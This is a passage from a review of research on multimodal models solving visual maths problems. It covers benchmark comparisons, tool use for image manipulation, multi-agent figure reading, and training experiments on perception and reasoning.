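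Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Visual Question Answering on MathVerse Vision-Only (testmini)* (2026) lists Draw2Think first with 91.0%, ahead of college students with 66.7%. The two figures are not comparable, because the first covers only the plane geometry problems and the second covers all 788 problems in the subset. The larger gain since 2024 came without tools, from GPT-4V's 31.6% on the vision-only version to Gemini 3 Flash's 87.5% on the plane geometry problems in that version.

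Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave o3 a more general tool, a Python environment in which it could crop, enlarge and rotate pictures. Its average score rose from 55.8% to 82.7% on puzzles with objects and from 33.8% to 50.4% on puzzles with shapes. The largest gain was on identifying rotated objects, from 40.2% to 91.8%. A program can rotate a picture and compare it with each option, so the model doesn't have to imagine the rotation. This experiment doesn't show whether the tool helped the model to see or to reason, because the tool changed the pictures, the calculations and the time spent on them all at once.

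### Several models checking one picture

Other researchers have several copies or kinds of model work on a problem together. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *M3-ACE* that most failures in visual maths came from wrong or missing visual evidence, and that models were too confident in their first reading for rounds of self-reflection to help much. Their system therefore has several agents extract the facts from the figure, compare their lists and refine them before any model solves the problem. It involves no training, and the help each model receives is the other agents' readings of the figure.

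Such a system raises p only if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each read a figure correctly 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If they all misread the same faint right-angle mark, the majority misreads it too.

Having several agents reason together helps less with errors in reading the image. Wang and colleagues tested four multi-agent systems on MAMath-Bench. The best one solved 58.8% of the text problems, which are easier, and 30.3% of the image problems. On the image problems, it did no better than GPT-4.1 working alone.

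### Where the experiments disagree

On ACRE, better descriptions added 48 points to a weak model's score, but in *Math Blind*, a gain of more than 30 points in reading plane figures raised the score by at most 4. Most of this difference comes from the tasks. ACRE's rules are simple, and LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5% of the items once it had good descriptions. School geometry needs theorems and several steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 38.9% of the MathLens problems from a complete description, and better reading can't add much when reasoning is this weak.

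The training experiments give conflicting results on which skill to train first. Two studies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B can be compared fairly directly on MATH-Vision, because the untrained model scored 25% in both. Training on text added 4.6 points, and training on diagrams added 2.2. *GeoPQA* found that a 3-billion-parameter model did better when it learned to read diagrams first. Size may explain the difference, since a smaller model probably reads diagrams worse and so gains less from reasoning practice. The task may also matter, because the *GeoPQA* problems are more purely geometric, and no experiment here varies size and task separately.

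Comparing scores across papers is risky even for the same model and benchmark. Before any added training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.8% on MathVista in *X-REASONER* and 68.2% in *Math Blind*. This 5.4-point difference presumably comes from prompts and settings, and it is larger than any benchmark gain from diagram training. Against the 68.2% baseline, the gain from training on text would be less than a point.

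Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained an average of 2.1 points over the four benchmarks in *Math Blind*, less than the 2.8 points gained by the 7-billion-parameter version. The formula suggests the opposite, since a larger model reasons better and should gain more from the same improvement in reading. The reading skills that the training improved were probably not the ones holding the larger model back.

Results also depend on the model's generation. In VRIQ, a correct description added about 21 points for LLaVA-1.6, 14 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3 for GPT-4o, which already described most of the puzzles correctly. All the experiments that trained perception or reasoning used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters released by 2025, so their results are a weak guide to models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.
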